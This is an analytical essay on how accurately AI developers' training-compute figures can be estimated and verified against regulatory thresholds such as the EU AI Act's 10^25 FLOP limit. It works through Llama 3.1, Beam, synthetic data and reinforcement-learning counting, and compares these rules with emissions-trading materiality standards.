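SB 53 applies a materiality standard to developers' statements about risk, but not to their counts of operations. It forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risks from their models, and exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A legislator could easily write a similar rule for compute reports, but it would need to define "materially" for a count close to 10^26 operations.

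SB 53 also has a revenue threshold, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Large companies usually have their revenue audited, and their auditors decide which errors are material under decades-old professional standards. But the same company can calculate its training compute on a spreadsheet that nobody outside the company sees.

Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits from 2028, may bring the two closer together. An auditor who has to confirm whether a model falls under a compute threshold will need to know how much imprecision to accept and which mistakes to report. If the rules don't specify this, each audit firm will probably choose its own figure, and 5% is the one auditors know best.

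### The argument that precision is pointless

Training compute is only loosely related to what a model can do, so a 30% error may seem unimportant. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. One of its examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech. That is ten times the compute that indicates a general-purpose model, but the model isn't general-purpose because its task is too narrow.

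The thresholds are also rather arbitrary. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) recounts that the Commission proposed 10^22 FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model in the spring of 2025, then raised it to 10^23 in the final guidelines. The Commission had decided that several of its smaller reference models, which academics and non-profit groups had trained for research, were not typical of the models it wanted to cover. A 30% error in a developer's compute figure looks trivial beside a tenfold change in the threshold within three months.

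Progress in training methods strengthens the argument. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. If this efficiency improves threefold each year, the time it takes to make up for a 30% difference in compute is

12 × ln(1.3) / ln(3) ≈ 2.9 months

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a 30% difference in compute equals about 1.8 months of progress. A model that took 30% more compute than its developer reported is thus about as capable as one that another developer trained two or three months later and correctly reported at the same figure. After a full year of threefold to sixfold improvement, a developer can match an old 10^25 model with between 1.7 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is far below the threshold and a much larger difference than any plausible counting error.

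All this is a good reason not to demand a count accurate to 1%, and it shows that the Commission needs its power to designate models below the threshold. Errors near the threshold can still do harm, because the legal consequences depend on the count and not on the model's capability. Many countries similarly let people drive at 18. Age is a crude proxy for being a safe driver, but the licensing office still needs the correct date of birth, since it could otherwise treat two people of the same age differently.

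The two kinds of error also differ in who controls them. A developer chooses the assumptions in its own estimate, but no single developer decides how fast the field becomes more efficient. A provider whose best estimate is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP at a utilisation of 51% gets 9.9 × 10^24 if it assumes 48% instead. Both results are well inside the 30% margin. The provider must use its best judgement, so it may not choose 48% only because the result is more convenient, but an outsider would need the utilisation logs to detect this.

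A fairly accurate count need not take much extra work either. A position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, points out that providers already have to track compute for other purposes, such as calculating energy consumption. It accepts compute as an imperfect indicator for now and prefers it to the amount of training data, because risk and performance depend more on data quality than on volume.

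A more radical answer to the crude proxy is to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as in California. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, and should do so when technical progress makes the old figure obsolete. A higher threshold would spare developers of models that are no longer among the most advanced. It would also move the doubtful range to between 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP. Fewer developers might fall in that range, but each would have more at stake, because a training run of that size costs roughly ten times as much as one at the current threshold on the same chips.

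Legislators could also rely less on compute and more on tests of what a model can do. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is a study of how to do this, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Tests measure capability more directly than compute does, but their results are uncertain too. If a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly, chance in the selection of questions alone makes the score uncertain by about four percentage points either way. An authority that set the limit at 70% would therefore have to decide how to treat a model that scored 69%.

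## Llama 3.1: two estimates of the same training run

The Commission lets a provider estimate training compute from its chips or from the design of its model. If the two methods gave very different answers for the same training run, a 30% margin around either answer would mean little. Meta published the inputs needed to compare the two methods on Llama 3.1, a family of language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that it released in July 2024.

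These models are old by the field's standards. For many newer open models, outsiders know the parameter and token counts, which are enough for the architecture-based estimate. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the formula to estimate the compute of 13 models from other developers, including several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Chip-hours and utilisation are harder to find. Reflection AI recently published both in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and its figures are a useful check on Meta's.

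### The 405-billion-parameter model

Meta trained its largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), puts the training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what the simple formula gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out most of the computation in *attention*, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same passage. Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result with a more detailed count that includes this computation. The detailed count is 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

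The model's dimensions explain the difference. It has 126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide. Comparing a token with one earlier token takes about four operations per number in each layer, and training triples this, just as it turns two operations per parameter into six. Each earlier token therefore costs

12 × 126 × 16,384 ≈ 2.5 × 10^7 operations

Most of the training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, in which a token has on average about 4,000 others before it. This adds 10^11 operations to the 2.43 × 10^12 that the formula assigns to each token, or 4%. In the longest passages, of about 131,000 tokens, it adds 67%. Erben and colleagues estimate that very long passages made up about 5% of the training, which makes the average addition about 7% and the total 4.07 × 10^25 operations, practically the same as the detailed count.

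The chip maker NVIDIA uses a slightly higher figure when it tests how fast its chips train this model. It counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a passage of 8,192 tokens, which would bring the whole training run to 4.1 × 10^25 operations even without any long passages. NVIDIA seems to include comparisons with later tokens, which the model cannot use when it predicts the next one. These comparisons belong in the count if the software performs them and discards the result, but not if it skips them.

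The highest of these counts is 9% above the lowest, although all are for the same model and the same tokens. That difference hardly matters for a model at nearly four times the EU threshold.

For the hardware-based estimate, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip. The chip's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. The technical paper reports a utilisation of 38% to 43%, so 40% is a reasonable value:

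(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This figure is 16% above the simple formula and 8% above the detailed count. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the middle of the three speeds Meta reports, the operations in the detailed count would take 28.2 million GPU-hours, 2.6 million fewer than the model card lists.

Some of those hours were probably lost to breakdowns. Meta lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from the chips' memory, though Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures lowered utilisation by only about 1%. The two inputs may also cover different stages of training. The model card's token count refers only to pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from text, while the GPU-hours are the total for training each model and may include later tuning.

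### The 70-billion-parameter model

For the 70B model, the card gives 7.0 million GPU-hours and "15T+" tokens, meaning somewhat more than 15 trillion. The formula gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

and the hardware method at 40% utilisation gives

(7.0 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The first result is 37% below the EU threshold. The second is 9.97 × 10^24 before rounding, which is 0.3% below the threshold. Rounding the chip's peak speed to 10^15 raises the second result to 1.01 × 10^25, which puts the model above the threshold.

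For each of the three models, the last column of the table gives the utilisation at which the hardware method would produce the same result as the formula.

| Model | GPU-hours (millions) | Formula (FLOP) | Hardware at 40% (FLOP) | Ratio | Matching utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405B | 30.84 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 | 35% |
| 70B | 7.0 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 | 25% |
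| 8B | 1.46 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.9 | 14% |

The gap grows as the models get smaller. For the 70B model, it already exceeds the Commission's 30% margin, whichever estimate is used as the baseline.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Attention explains part of the pattern, because it makes up a larger share of the computation in a small model. For the 70B model, it adds 8% to the count when passages are about 8,000 tokens long. If 5% of the training used the longest passages, as for the 405B model, attention adds 13% on average, which raises the count to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the matching utilisation to 29%.

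Rounded inputs add a little more. The layer sizes Meta published add up to 70.6 billion parameters, so using the 70 billion in the model's name understates the parameter count by less than 1%. If "15T+" means 15.6 trillion tokens, as for the largest model, the compute estimate rises by another 4%. Rounding can matter more elsewhere. *UberWeb* lists one model at 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens and 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but those inputs give 8.4 × 10^22. The model may have about 7.75 billion parameters, or someone may have made a mistake, and an outsider can't tell which from the table.

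The 70B run probably had lower utilization than the 405B run even while it was training, which would explain the rest of the difference. The 38% to 43% figures are measurements of the 405B model, and Meta trained its smaller models on a different type of network. Lost time could also explain the difference, but if the chips reached 40% utilization whenever they were training, an average of 29% would mean that more than a quarter of the 7.0 million GPU-hours contributed nothing to the model. That seems high, because the same calculation for the 405B model leaves less than a tenth of the hours unexplained.

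Some developers also save memory by having their chips repeat calculations. Chips normally store the intermediate results of each layer, called *activations*, until they have calculated how to adjust the parameters. A developer can instead discard the activations and recalculate them when needed. Doing this for the whole model takes another two operations per parameter, making eight instead of the six in the formula. That would raise the total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 8.4 × 10^24 operations. But Meta trained on passages of 8,000 tokens without doing this, so recalculation can't explain much of the gap here.

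Assuming the wrong number format can cause a larger error than any of these. In an 8-bit format, the H100's peak speed doubles to 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second. An outsider who wrongly assumed 8-bit training at 40% utilisation would estimate 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the 70B model, twice the threshold. When chips run several jobs in different formats at once, Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed of the smallest format, and accept that this may overstate the total.

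If the developer itself used the 8-bit peak speed to calculate the compute for 16-bit training, that would be a mistake like the clerk's, because the developer knows which format it used and NVIDIA publishes the peak speed for each.

For this model, the formula deserves more trust than the hardware estimate. Meta knows how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it used, whereas the 40% utilisation assumed in the hardware estimate comes from a different model. A utilisation of 25% or 29% would also fall within the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give as the usual range for language models. An authority that saw only the 7.0 million GPU-hours might suspect Meta of leaving out a third of its operations when it had left out few.

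### A recent model with a known utilisation

Reflection AI's Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. The company pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The run took 21.9 days on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips, and the company assumes a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip.

Utilisation was 21% when the run was going smoothly and 18% on average, because the chips needed time to get back to full speed after each restart. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that contributed to the final model. Allowing for both gives

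6,144 × (21.9 × 86,400) × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.18 × 0.77 ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

which is within 9% of the formula. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates, and assumed 40% utilisation with no lost time, would get 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. That is three times as much and above the EU threshold.

The Beam run also lost time to interruptions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 103 recoveries, and the chips typically took about an hour to get back near full speed after a restart. The company used the cluster for other purposes for another 1.7 days. After a planned relaunch for the last fifth of the run, the productive share of the time rose from 73% to 92%, so a single standard deduction for downtime would have been wrong even within this run.

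The close agreement between Beam's two estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because they aren't independent. Reflection AI calculated utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the active parameters, then dividing by the peak speed. The hardware-based estimate multiplies utilisation by the same peak speed, which cancels the division and leaves the formula used in the other estimate. If the company's software had counted 10% too few tokens in every step, both estimates would be 10% too low and would still agree. Comparing them would reveal an omitted training stage only if its chip-hours were still in the total.

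The comparison therefore tests whether the hours and the steps are consistent with each other, much as a verifier compares a ledger with its own monthly totals. This is useful, but it doesn't draw on outside evidence, whereas a verifier at a power station can also check the supplier's delivery notes.

### Twenty-three models with both estimates

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models in the research organisation Epoch AI's database. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average (standard deviation 0.68). They also cite earlier work in which the methods usually agreed and differed by at most a factor of two.

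The factor of two looks too low as an upper limit. One standard deviation above the average is 2.1, so a few of the 23 pairs probably differed by more. With an assumed utilisation of 40%, the two estimates differ by a factor of about three for both the 8B model and Beam. Even the average gap, a factor of 1.4, is far too wide for a test like the 5% level. An authority that objected whenever a provider's two estimates differed by more than 5% would object to most honest providers, including Reflection AI.

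Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both estimates and combine them. In the main text, they use the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two estimates), but in the annex with practical guidance they recommend the harmonic mean (twice the product divided by the sum). The table shows both means and the ordinary average for the 70B model and for a hypothetical model with estimates of 8.0 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

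| Method | 70B model (FLOP) | Hypothetical model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 7.7 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Geometric mean | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Ordinary average | 8.1 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The choice makes no legal difference for the 70B model, but it does for the hypothetical model, which is below the EU threshold on the harmonic mean and above it on the other two.

When two estimates differ, the harmonic mean is the lowest of the three means and is always less than twice the smaller estimate. A provider that wants to stay below a threshold would therefore prefer it. The geometric mean has a better justification, because it is equally far from both estimates in relative terms. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is about 18% above the lower estimate, and the higher estimate is about 18% above the geometric mean.

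Any average is unreliable if one of the estimates rests on a bad guess. For Beam, the harmonic mean of 3.3 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 is 5.1 × 10^24, about 50% more than the formula gives. Finding out why the estimates differ is better, and for Beam the published utilisation explains nearly all of the difference. Erben and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend a more detailed calculation when the estimates are far apart.

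The study would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the provider has broken the rules. This limit is very generous. A provider whose chips performed 5 × 10^25 operations could report an architecture-based estimate of 6 × 10^24, about an eighth of the true amount, and stay within it. The study recommends that the authority still ask for a justification in such cases. But if honest estimates can differ by a factor of two or three, a gap of four or five would justify that request while being only weak evidence of a violation.

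### What an outsider could detect

The smallest error an outsider could find depends on whether they have access to a cloud company's records, the electricity bill or the developer's own logs.

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it charges for them. These records should be accurate to within a percent or so. But the authority would still have to guess the utilisation, and over the usual range of 20% to 60%, the 70B model's GPU-hours correspond to between 5.0 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that achieved 40% could claim 20%, report half of its operations and still match the billing records. The unreported operations would equal 100% of the reported figure, twenty times the 5% level for emissions.

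A dishonest developer could also hide training in time it reports as lost, because a bill for chip-hours is the same whether the chips were training or waiting for a restart. The 23% of Beam's run that did not contribute to the final model was about 740,000 GPU-hours. Training at the steady utilisation of 21% during those hours would have added 1.3 × 10^24 operations, more than a third of what the formula gives for the whole run. Nothing suggests that Reflection AI did this, and its report explains where the time went.

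Erben and colleagues think the cloud company could improve its estimate somewhat by also recording how much data moves between chips, but they still regard the result as only an upper bound on the size of the training run. A developer could also spread its training over several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in its own data centres, so there is no outside bill.

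The authority could also estimate chip-hours from electricity use. At 700 watts per chip, the 70B model's GPU-hours come to 4.9 million kilowatt-hours, before cooling. Readings from a separate electricity meter could reveal that a developer had left out a large block of chip-hours. But the authority would have to separate this run from everything else in the building, and it still wouldn't know the utilisation.

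The emissions figures in Meta's model card cannot independently confirm the GPU-hours. They come to about 290 tonnes of CO2 per million GPU-hours for each of the three models, so Meta evidently calculated them from the GPU-hours.

A detailed power record might reveal something about utilisation, because chips draw less power when idle. Meta's paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describes swings of tens of megawatts when all the chips pause together. It also reports that training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, because the chips slow down in the midday heat. That variation is about as large as the error a verifier may leave uncorrected at a big power station.

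The developer's own logs are much better evidence. NVIDIA's instructions for its speed test include an example log with 50 training steps, 12,600 passages processed and a time of 12.8 seconds for the last step. Each step covers 252 passages, which matches the logged total (50 × 252 = 12,600). An auditor can multiply the 12,600 passages by 2.17 × 10^16 operations per passage to get 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP for the test, without knowing the peak speed or the utilisation.

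The same method works for a full run. At 16 million tokens per step, the batch size Meta reports for its largest model, a trillion tokens takes 62,500 steps. An auditor who compares the step numbers with the saved copies of the model would be very unlikely to miss a gap of that size. With complete logs, the auditor could probably detect that 1% of the tokens had been left out. The rule would also have to specify how to convert tokens into operations, because different ways of counting attention in the 405B model produce a spread of 9%.

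Logs also have practical limits. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. This would greatly reduce the amount of data, but a developer could adjust an average utilisation figure more easily than thousands of matching records. If several programs share a chip, the developer can't measure how much of it each one used.

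A developer that falsifies its logs could make the false figures agree with each other. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a provider's own figures can't reliably expose fraud, and that direct verification would require the authority, or someone it trusts, to have access to the hardware. They discuss proposals for chips that record their own activity, but the technology didn't exist when they wrote in 2025. They also suggest inferring compute from a model's test results. That might expose a model that performs far too well for its reported compute, but a developer with better data or methods would look equally suspicious.

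### The comparison with invoiced fuel

The European Commission calls training compute "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", which is true for a provider with good records. Checking the estimate from outside is much harder. Fuel use is easier to check because the supplier measures each delivery with a calibrated, certified meter and sends an invoice. The supplier wants to be paid for every tonne, while the operator wants to report as few tonnes as possible, so the two have little reason to make the same mistake.

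Of the inputs to a training compute estimate, only chip-hours are invoiced, and only if the developer rents its chips. No outside company bills the developer for the tokens processed in training or measures the chips' utilisation. Converting chip-hours, the input with the best independent evidence, into training compute therefore requires a utilisation percentage that only the developer knows.

An authority can't enforce an error tolerance smaller than the uncertainty in its evidence. With only a cloud bill, it couldn't enforce a 5% limit on errors in the total, because it couldn't tell a correct report from one that is 50% too low. Such a limit could even do harm, because a careful developer that found a 7% error in its own logs would have to report it, while a developer that claimed an implausibly low utilisation would probably not be challenged.

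A limit of a few percent on omitted tokens seems realistic if verifiers have access to the logs and the law fixes the formula. The emissions rules could set their 5% and 2% levels because operators already had invoices and stock records that verifiers could inspect. In AI, the equivalent records are on the developer's servers, and the developer decides how long to keep them unless the law sets a period.

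## Compute left out of the count

A developer with excellent logs can still report far too little training compute if it leaves out a whole phase of the work. Similarly, an emissions report that leaves out a fuel tank is misstated even if the meters on the other tanks are accurate. Omissions are harder to recognise in a compute report because developers also use their chips to generate data, test unfinished models and run experiments that fail. Leaving out one of these uses counts as an omission only if the rules require it to be included in the total.

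### What the European Commission counts

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the cumulative computation used for training. According to Recital 111 of the AI Act, this includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model has written. The European Commission's guidelines turn the recital into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and they give examples of compute that does and does not count.

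| Activity | Does it count toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | Need not |
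| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Need not |
| Training a parent model from which the new model learns | Need not |
| Training a reward model, which scores the new model's answers | Need not |
| Recalculating activations to save memory | Need not |

The Commission may change the list of exclusions as the technology develops. For a model without systemic risk, it uses a narrower definition that covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A developer might therefore need two different totals for the same model, one to compare with 10^23 FLOP and one to compare with 10^25.

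A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must also count the compute for the 90 discarded samples, because it needed all 100 to find those 10. It must count the whole batch even if it keeps only one sample. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer throws away all the results, it need not count that compute. This exception makes sense in principle, because nothing from the failed batch reached the model. In practice, someone has to decide whether 900 rejected batches out of 1,000 were discarded samples or failed experiments, and a developer close to the threshold would prefer to call them experiments.

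Public data is exempt because it may be impossible to tell it apart from other text on the internet. The exemption could tempt a developer to publish a dataset just to lower its compute count. The guidelines don't specify whether the data must be public before training begins.

The list exempts only the training of a parent model or a reward model, not running one, so the general rule seems to include the operations a reward model performs when it scores answers.

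### An invented model

A hypothetical example shows how much an omission can matter. The developer of a language model reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, 4% below the threshold, and estimates the uncertainty in the figure for each phase.

| Phase | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Uncertainty | Uncertainty (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 | 10% | 0.80 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 40% | 0.48 |
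| Synthetic data | 0.4 | 50% | 0.20 |
| Total | 9.6 | | |

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. For the synthetic data, the developer used another model with 400 billion parameters, and the finished dataset contains 500 billion tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, since the generating model isn't learning anything:

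2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^11) = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

However, the developer kept only a tenth of what the generating model wrote. The model actually wrote 5 trillion tokens, which took 4.0 × 10^24 operations. The correct total is

(8.0 + 1.2 + 4.0) × 10^24 = 1.32 × 10^25 FLOP

The omission is 3.6 × 10^24 operations, or 37.5% of the reported figure, and the correct total is well above the threshold.

This is a misstatement, not a measurement problem. The developer may know exactly how large the generating model is and how many tokens the dataset contains. It applied a sound formula to the wrong number of tokens and can correct the result by multiplying by ten.

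The omission also exceeds the Commission's 30% margin, which extends to 1.25 × 10^25 for this report, so it doesn't matter here whether the margin covers mistakes.

### Unused attempts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning compute is easy to undercount because the usual formula, six operations per parameter per token, covers the tokens the model learns from but omits the compute used to generate them.

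Suppose the invented model makes four attempts at each task and learns from one. Generating the four attempts takes 4 × 2 = 8 operations per parameter for each token the model learns from, and learning from that token takes another 6. The formula counts only the 6 operations for learning, out of 14 in total. A developer that relied on the formula alone would report about 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP for this phase instead of 1.2 × 10^24.

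The gap can be much wider. Erben and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move during training took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, because the program searched through many possible continuations. Learning from that move took only about 10^11. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

Research papers often give a single total for RL post-training compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides it into generating attempts, updating the model and running the reward model, and recommends that papers report this breakdown along with the total. The breakdown would also let a verifier see at once if a developer had entered zero for generating attempts.

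### Adding up the uncertainty

Even without an omission, the total of 9.6 × 10^24 is uncertain because each phase is. If the errors in the three phases are independent, they partly cancel, and the usual formula gives

√(0.80² + 0.48² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.95

This is about 10% of the total. If all three errors move in the same direction, the developer has to add them:

0.80 + 0.48 + 0.20 = 1.48

This is about 15%. The true total could then be as high as 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still below the 1.32 × 10^25 that the developer should have reported. The calculation covers only what the developer put in the table, so it can't account for the missing samples.

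A shared utilisation figure is a likely reason for errors to move together. Suppose the developer knows the chip-hours for each phase but measured utilisation only in pre-training, at 40%. It assumes that reinforcement learning achieves half of that and data generation a quarter. If the true figure for pre-training was 36% and those ratios are right, all three estimates are 11% too high, so the errors don't cancel. The 15% is a worst case, because it assumes that every phase is at the limit of its range in the same direction. If the errors have some shared causes and some separate ones, the uncertainty would lie between 10% and 15%.

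Researchers outside the companies make shared assumptions too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what several companies spent on training their models. In each of 50,000 simulations, they drew one utilisation figure and applied it to every model, because they thought utilisation depended mostly on market-wide conditions. If that figure is too low, the estimated cost of every model is too high, and including more models doesn't average out the error.

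Their ranges also suggest that 40% is a modest uncertainty for reinforcement learning. They assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, but for reinforcement learning the main text gives 5% to 20% and the appendix 1% to 10%. A developer that applied a pre-training figure of 25% to reinforcement learning that ran at 10% would count two and a half times as many operations as it performed. This overstatement could partly hide an omission in the synthetic data if a verifier let the two offset each other.

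The developer gains most by improving its largest estimate. If it halves the uncertainty of its pre-training estimate to 5%, the uncertainty of the total falls from 9.9% to 6.8%, assuming independent errors. If it halves the uncertainty of its synthetic data estimate instead, the uncertainty of the total falls only to 9.8%. A rough estimate is therefore good enough for a small phase, as long as the phase really is small.

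### Whether synthetic data should count at all

Erben and colleagues, whose study for the Joint Research Centre does not represent the Commission's position, would leave most synthetic data out of the count. They would count an activity if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games count because they reflected how well the program played at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another program. A set of solved mathematics problems doesn't count, because the developer could store it and reuse it for a different model.

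The study compares reusable synthetic data with text written by people, which adds nothing to training compute however long it took to write. It also argues that the rules shouldn't favour a company that buys its data over one that generates the same data itself. The Commission formally treats both alike, since the compute used to generate data that isn't public counts whoever generated it. But a buyer may not know how large the generating model was or how many samples the seller discarded, so it may have to guess how much compute was used.

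The study's other objection is that rejection rates vary too much to assign a fixed amount of compute to each sample. One developer might keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100. This would be a serious problem for an outsider who saw only the finished dataset, but a developer that logs how many tokens it generated doesn't need a fixed amount per sample.

The strongest reason to count synthetic data is that developers can use it to replace some of the training. A developer that uses 4 × 10^24 operations to write and select data presumably expects a better model. If those operations didn't count, the developer could move work from training to data generation and stay below the threshold. The study also acknowledges that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, which makes the study's recommendation hard to reconcile with the Act.

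The choice of rule changes the invented model's total more than any of the measurement errors above.

| Counting rule | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| European Commission, all generated samples | 1.32 × 10^25 |
| Developer's mistake, kept samples only | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues, no reusable synthetic data | 9.2 × 10^24 |

Under the study's rule, the developer has reported slightly too much compute. A compute figure is therefore hard to check unless the developer also reports which rule it followed.

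The two approaches also differ on models assembled from existing ones. If a developer combines ten models that each took 2 × 10^24 FLOP into one larger model, the Commission's rule appears to give at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The study would by default count only the largest component, here 2 × 10^24 FLOP, on the grounds that combining models mostly reuses abilities they already have. It notes, however, that developers could use this default to hide operations and that regulators might then have to count all ten.

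### The 20% rule and small emission sources

Erben and colleagues also propose a *practical significance threshold*. A provider wouldn't have to track activities in detail if they jointly account for less than 20% of total training compute. The provider would certify that these activities stay below the limit, though the authority could still ask it to count a particular technique. Since the study treats such a request as the exception, the provider could apparently leave the other activities out of the total.

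The 20% figure comes from disagreement between estimation methods. Taking the geometric mean reduces the average gap to about 18%, which the study rounds up. The study argues that anything smaller is within measurement noise, and that compute thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart anyway.

This argument confuses permitted uncertainty with misstatement, since leaving something out always makes the total too low. A provider that left out 19% of the compute could report a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations as having taken 9.7 × 10^24. An omission of 20% of the true total is 25% of the reported total, five times the ordinary 5% materiality level for emissions.

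The invented model shows another weakness of the rule. By the developer's own figures, reinforcement learning and synthetic data make up 17% of the total, so the developer could certify that both are insignificant and report only 8.0 × 10^24. Their true share is 39%, but the developer would have to count the discarded samples to discover this, which is the kind of work the rule is meant to avoid.

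The proposal sensibly applies the limit to all small activities together, so a provider can't leave out ten phases of 10% each. It is also sensible to allow some omissions, because some activities are too small to be worth counting precisely. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from the research institute AllenAI, one late stage of training on preferred answers took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model.

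The EU ETS saves operators this effort without letting them leave anything out. Article 19 of the monitoring regulation defines two classes of small *source streams*, meaning fuels or materials that cause emissions. *Minor* source streams jointly account for less than 5,000 tonnes of fossil CO2 a year, or less than 10% of the total up to a maximum of 100,000 tonnes, whichever is greater. *De minimis* source streams are the very small ones described earlier.

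At a plant that emits 600,000 tonnes, the limit is 10% (60,000 tonnes) for minor streams and 2% (12,000 tonnes) for de minimis streams. The operator may measure minor streams with a lower tier if a better one is impractical or too expensive, and may use conservative estimates for de minimis streams. It still reports the emissions from both and surrenders allowances for them.

Under the same percentages, reinforcement learning would be a major source of the invented model's compute, at 12.5% of the reported total. Synthetic data would appear minor, at 4%, so the developer could estimate it roughly. Even a rough estimate would probably have revealed the undercount, because a conservative one would have to include every sample the generating model might have produced. Synthetic data actually accounts for 30% of the corrected total, which would not be minor under any version of these rules.

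### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data in recent models

In older models, the phases after pre-training used so little compute that leaving them out hardly changed the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the following year, they estimate that all training after pre-training took about 20% of the compute budget, so a developer that left it out would have reported a total about a fifth too low.

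Digital Applied's marketing blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the software company Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its coding model Composer 1.5 than for pre-training the base model. If that is right, a count of pre-training alone would miss more than half of the total. This is a second-hand account of one model, so it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

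The general trend is clearer than the amounts of compute involved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pre-training runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* cautions that there is little data on scaling up reinforcement learning and that developers have probably become more efficient at it.

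Research on the best way to divide compute doesn't settle how far the shift toward reinforcement learning will go. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning should receive a larger share as the total budget grows. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls, and pre-training remains the largest phase. Both papers study the most efficient division, which companies may not choose.

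The use of synthetic data has also grown. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, estimates that the latest language models are trained on trillions of synthetic tokens, about as many as they get from unaltered text. NVIDIA used models to rephrase around 2 trillion tokens of web text for one dataset, and the Chinese company Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning for its GLM-4.5 models. The invented developer's dataset is the same size as Z.ai's, but its generating model and rejection rate are assumptions.

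Chip-hours give another indication of scale. A project described by EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing partnership, sets aside about 2.9 million hours on H100 chips to generate synthetic data, and 1.7 million to test the data by training models on them. At an assumed utilisation of 10%, generating the data would take

(2.9 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.1 ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

If the project makes the data public, developers who train on them do not have to count the compute used to generate them. A company that generated the same data and kept them private would have to add that compute, a tenth of the EU threshold, to its total.

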